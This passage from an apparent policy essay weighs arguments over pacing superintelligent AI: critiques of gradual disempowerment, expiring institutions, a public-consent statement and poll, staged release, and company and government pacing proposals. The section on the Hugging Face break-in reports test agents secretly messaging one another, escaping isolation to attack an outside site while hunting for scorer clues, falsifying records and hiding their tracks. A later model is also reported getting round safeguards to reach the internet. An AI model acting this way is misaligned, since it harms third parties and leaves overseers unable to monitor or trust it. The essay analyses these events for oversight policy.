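In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them. The society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight back. They would do this at different times in different places, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a *social singularity*, an upheaval large enough to redirect AI's development.

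He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These cases show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the mills kept their machines. The Swing rioters did better, since farmers in many districts were slow to bring threshing machines back, but the courts had 19 people hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia.

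A more hopeful example is the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. After nearly five months, the studios agreed not to make writers use AI. The writers won because the studios had no other good way of getting scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away this kind of bargaining power. They also anticipate the objection that people would notice and organise, and reply that an automated police force could stop protests before they grew.

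Both sides could be right about different stages. Suppose competition removes 3 percentage points of human influence every year, and political resistance restores up to 5 points, in proportion to the influence people still have. A society with 90 percent of its influence can restore 4.5 points a year, which more than offsets the loss. Below 60 percent, resistance restores less than competition removes. A society at 55 percent would lose only a quarter of a point in the first year, but all its influence in about 50 years. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how corrective feedback can work well for a long time and then fail, and why the failure might be hard to notice at first.

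Jedlička's critique is therefore a strong argument against treating gradual disempowerment as the default future, but a much weaker one against the claim that the loss would be permanent if it happened. He concedes most of this, saying that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at and that societies that have escaped past traps may simply have been lucky. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His point about different regions is more reassuring, because a country that kept people in charge would show others what they were losing, though it would also have to withstand competition from countries that hadn't.

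### Keeping good futures within reach

MacAskill's *viatopia* is an intermediate society on track for a near-best future. With this idea, he looks for a position between planning the ideal society and solving problems one at a time. In *Viatopia*, Forethought compares such a society to high ground that lost travellers climb to get a view, and to an education that helps a teenager who has no career in mind. MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might contain adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of goods that any rational person would want, whatever their plans.

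The list includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the arrangements that do so hard to overturn. These aims are in tension. In his 2022 book he called this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's worry about central authorities applies here too.

One way to ease the tension is to give new institutions an end date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that any major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew it. Because AI might cause a lot of change in a few years, the deadline could instead depend on how much computing had taken place. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789. He thought every law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always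 to the living generation" and he calculated that most of the adults who had made the law would be dead by then.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. The United States, which had dominated the interim arrangement, accepted less control under the permanent one.

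However, end dates don't guarantee a real choice. Britain's income tax legally expires every year, and Parliament always renews it. A government that is close to being able to extend its hold on power indefinitely could also use its temporary powers to abolish the deadline. A renewal clause protects people only if they still have the power to refuse renewal when the date comes.

MacAskill also wants to delay decisions that would be hard to reverse. Governments could agree not to claim resources in space until they had settled how to share them, or to restrict activity there only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A treaty could require international consent for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks this requirement might meet little opposition today, which is plausible because hardly anyone expects to make the trip soon or knows who would gain from it.

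Delay is harder to arrange when one side is close to winning. MacAskill hopes that rival powers could slow an intelligence explosion together, because each would see the other cheating and could respond. With the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a country that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round, while one that breaks it gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round. Keeping the promise gives a higher expected total if the chance of another round is always above one half. But if a few months of cheating could bring a decisive lead, there might be no next round, and he admits that the temptation to cheat could be strong. He offers all these proposals as ideas for further study and expects many to be misguided.

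### How much would people have to agree on?

A temporary rule requires much less agreement than a permanent one. People who disagree about God or the good life can accept a 20-year law, because each may hope to win the argument later. They need to agree on a date and a procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even long reflection would bring agreement on final values, so needing less agreement is a considerable advantage.

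Some agreement is still necessary. Someone already certain which future is best gains nothing by keeping the others open, and someone dying of old age may not want to wait for a debate about longer lives. Charbel Raphael, replying to MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the hard part of viatopia is making it a shared culture, since shared values usually come from history rather than design. He takes comfort from the United Nations Charter, which he says created "alignment without uniformity". Fifty countries, including the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union, signed it in June 1945. They signed after a war that had killed tens of millions of people, and the great powers insisted on a veto.

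People would also have to agree on which options to close for good. Hardly anyone would want the American ban on slavery to lapse every 20 years unless Congress renewed it. West Germany's founders faced this problem in 1949. They called their constitution a "Basic Law" because they meant it to be provisional, and it was to lapse once the German people freely adopted another. Yet they forbade any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The drafting council approved the text by 53 votes to 12, and Bavaria's parliament rejected it but accepted that it would be bound. Germans could have replaced the Basic Law when their country reunified in 1990, but they chose to keep it.

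## Should superintelligent AI wait for public and scientific agreement?

West Germany's founders could make their constitution provisional because later generations would be able to replace it. Many AI researchers doubt that people could replace a superintelligence that turned out badly, and some want governments to ban its development until there is both public and scientific agreement.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea also has "strong public buy-in". It had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026.

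The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, and five Nobel laureates. One was Daron Acemoglu, whose model of gradual adoption also favours caution. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, an AI adviser to the Pope, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

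These people agree on a one-sentence proposal more than on the reasons for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks a superintelligence would by definition be beyond human control, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building one immoral and unnecessary. If scientists solved the safety problem, Russell might want to lift the prohibition, while Fry and Moore might want to keep it. People with a similar mix of opinions agreed on the 14-day limit on embryo research until scientists came close to reaching it.

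### What the poll found

The institute published a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults, who read a short description of "superhuman AI" and then said how companies should develop it, if at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the headline figure of 64 percent into 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 percent who said developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe.

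Another 16 percent favoured development under current conditions, and 16 percent had no clear position. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) stresses that only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race. That is a generous reading, because his 95 percent includes people who were undecided or were content to leave development to normal business processes.

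Respondents also rated several policies separately, and many approved of policies that don't fit together well. Sixty-four percent backed an immediate pause until developers prove safety, but even more backed regulating AI like software, so at least 28 percent backed both. Most respondents had probably never thought about the choice, and a campaigning organisation had commissioned the questions. Still, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and only 12 percent opposed strong regulation, a gap too wide for the wording alone to explain.

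About two thirds of respondents expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway. Many Americans therefore seem to believe that a technology they distrust will arrive whatever they prefer.

### What would count as agreement?

The poll gives a rough idea of what public buy-in would take. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had asked for confirmation then approved of it, they and the people already in favour would make up 50 percent of the public. If "strong" buy-in means a two-thirds majority, nearly everyone undecided would also have to approve, or some of the people who said "never" would have to change their minds.

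Most Americans approved of IVF once they had seen a healthy baby, but people can't watch a superintelligence work safely before deciding whether to let anyone build one. They would have to rely on experts, which seems to be what many of them want. In a survey on who should decide, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators, while AI companies came fourth.

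The decision therefore depends mostly on the scientific condition, which is harder to meet than it looks. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is partly a prediction about how people will behave. They might all accept that a method works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it properly. It is also unclear which scientists would have to agree. Many of those who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them, and people with the same employer or training may make the same mistakes.

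The evidence would also be hard to gather. A drug company can test a medicine on a few volunteers before asking to sell it. Under a prohibition, scientists could study only systems weaker than a superintelligence, and they disagree about how much they can learn from those systems about stronger ones. Regulators would also have to decide where developers must stop. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a system better than people at nearly everything, so regulators would probably need a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power used.

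None of this makes the conditions unreasonable. If superintelligence might kill everyone, a developer who can't show that it is safe isn't entitled to go ahead just because safety is hard to show. But the signatories didn't say who should judge whether the conditions are met. Scientists' earlier call for "broad societal consensus" on embryo editing had the same problem.

### OpenAI's case for staged release

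OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long argued that people learn to make AI safe by using it. In 2019 it held back its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls that worry misplaced but says it led the company to "iterative deployment", which means releasing each system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition lets people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low."

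This is the incremental view applied to AI, and it includes Adams's belief that people form their values through experience. Its central assumption is that AI improves gradually. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, if each system is a modest improvement on the one before, the best way to make the next one safe is to study the current one. If AI instead jumped from toy problems to transforming the world, today's systems would be a poor guide, and developers could only practise being very careful. OpenAI used to expect a jump and now expects steady improvement.

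However, danger can increase suddenly even when ability improves steadily. A model that gets slightly better at finding flaws in software may become able to break into a network that it couldn't before. OpenAI partly allows for this, saying that it may restrict a dangerous system to trusted users or a controlled setting. Altman also expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious problems before it continues.

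Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, complained that the company's reasoning favours releasing a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The signatories of the statement put the burden of proof on the developer instead. OpenAI's presumption is defensible for a chatbot that a company can withdraw the next day, but it becomes less so as systems get harder to correct.

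### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour adoption without prior consensus, but they expect less of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that its transformative effects will take decades. Companies have to turn a new ability into a product, customers have to reorganise their work around it, and regulators have to catch up. Each step takes time, which gives a society many chances to notice problems.

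Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about dangerous uses, because a criminal can use a new tool at once, without waiting for an office to reorganise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they compare nonproliferation, in which governments try to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, with resilience, in which governments invest in making attacks less damaging.

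They doubt that nonproliferation would work for long. Governments could at least partly control nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They argue that if restrictions delay the spread of AI by a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences. This means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own weaknesses to cyberattacks, and checking orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks. The DNA checks help whether or not an attacker used AI.

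They also set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. A restriction is more extraordinary if it rests on harm that hasn't happened yet, if it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that each restriction will lead to a stronger one. The Trump administration has already provided an example of bypassing normal lawmaking. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public.

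*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. That is true, but slowness still helps trial and error because it gives people time to correct mistakes. It is harder to know whether the worst mistakes would happen during the slow part of the process, when firms and households adopt the technology.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 bears directly on this question. The company was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of copies of the models as agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents working on them found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

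Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents refused to take part.

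The break-in was fairly small and fairly reversible, which are two of the usual conditions for safe trial and error. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and no OpenAI customer lost data. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible.

It does badly on visibility. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity later that month. When the agents' traffic caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't know what the messages meant. They accidentally deleted the messages while rebuilding the affected system, then restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after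 the first message and three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the intrusion.

The agents also made the evidence less reliable. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined, though only in small ways. Unlike smog, the agents can adapt when people start to measure them. They got around one correction within days and experimented with hiding what they had done.

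The case is a problem for OpenAI's argument because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Staged release gives the public time to adapt to products, but this trial took place inside the company, and the risk fell partly on outsiders who had not agreed to it. Slow adoption offered no protection either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience holds up better, since the agents relied on exposed passwords and on flaws that stronger defences might have removed. But their objection to burdening companies for other people's crimes doesn't apply here, because no criminal misused the model and the developer was responsible for what its own agents did.

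### The best reply

OpenAI's defenders can call this an example of learning by small steps. A mistake did bearable damage, investigators explained it in public within weeks, and the company changed its practices while its models were still weak enough to stop. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". It paused part of its training and now requires continuous monitoring of its most capable models. If staff get a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to halt the work.

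OpenAI also says it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case that went better. The company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and withdrew access before anyone outside the company was hurt. It then wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

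The reply gives stronger evidence about what happened afterwards than about what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and METR did not check the company's account. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused work again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

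These events are good evidence that AI companies can still recover from mistakes, but also that they can miss serious ones for two months. That delay was tolerable because the models were pursuing a test score and could be shut down. It might not be tolerable with a system that could copy itself beyond anyone's reach, and OpenAI can't know how much stronger a model must become before even a small trial could have large effects. This is a reason to demand better detection before each increase in capability, but it doesn't by itself show that the whole public has to agree first.

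### Why a company may think it can't stop

Better detection takes time, and companies say they can't take that time because of competition. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's rule follows the reasoning of the race game, in which a company that stops alone loses influence and the risk remains. But if every company adopted the rule, only the leader could ever have to pause, and only if it was well ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rule might therefore never stop any company, and each could truthfully blame the others.

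Anthropic later showed that it had more freedom than this suggests. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said the delay was needed to strengthen safeguards and was not caused by an accident. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose by more than 10 percent that day, though they had fallen the week before and other news may have moved them.

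A company can slow down alone, but probably not for long. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop its successors. Amodei asked Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a company thinks it can wait if its rivals have to wait too.

### Pacing without universal agreement

Several groups have tried to create an alternative to racing that doesn't depend on everyone sharing the same values.

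In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the launch on 28 July, and by the next day the letter had 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees want the option to pause rather than a pause itself, so people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed now can both sign.

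Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman endorsed it within hours. The more specific second part came out with the November delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This moved OpenAI some way towards the statement's first condition, but not its second.

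Governments have done less. At the White House on 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

| Attempt | Whose agreement it needs | Does it bind anyone? | Position in early December 2026 |
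|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government, then other governments | No, it is a request | No new federal law |
| Amodei's proposals | Congress and, normally, the president | Yes, if they become law | Not enacted |
| Company pauses | The company's own managers | No, the managers can end them | Anthropic's main training run delayed until at least January |
| White House accord | The companies that signed and the president | No | In place, without real enforcement |
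| US–China dialogue | Both governments | It sets no limits on development | Agreed in September, with no binding limits announced |

None of these measures requires anyone to change their ultimate values. But the ones people could arrange quickly are not binding, and those that would be binding still need a law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that eleven weeks passed between Amodei's first essay and his second without any new law or real enforcement.

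David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, opposes the proposed rules as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use them to keep out small ones, which can't afford audits and risk assessments. This danger is real, and Anthropic would gain from it. Congress could reduce the danger by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Those rules then wouldn't cover small models that people can download and alter, which also worry many safety advocates.

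A law has become more likely. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and legislators are negotiating whether to add tighter controls on AI chip exports to a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. Amodei supports three such measures, including closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. These measures would slow foreign competitors and make their activities easier to monitor, giving a company or country the assurance it needs to hold back safely.

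An American law would have a limited effect without similar rules abroad. Suppose American companies were six months ahead of foreign ones, released two leading models a year, and lost 75 days to a compulsory wait after each. They would lose up to 150 days a year, so their lead could disappear in little more than a year if nobody else slowed down. Chip controls might extend that period, and Amodei has argued since January for using such a lead to build more carefully. But the United States would eventually need an agreement with China. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has endorsed the idea.

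People who signed the statement may find pacing inadequate, because it would still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly. Altman and Brockman's thresholds come closer to what the signers want, since a company that couldn't prove its safeguards would have to stop. Someone would have to decide what counts as proof, and Amodei would give much of that work to government agencies or licensed auditors, with a regulator able to block a release. His proposal requires less than agreement among scientists and the public, but it specifies who could block a release, which the statement does not.
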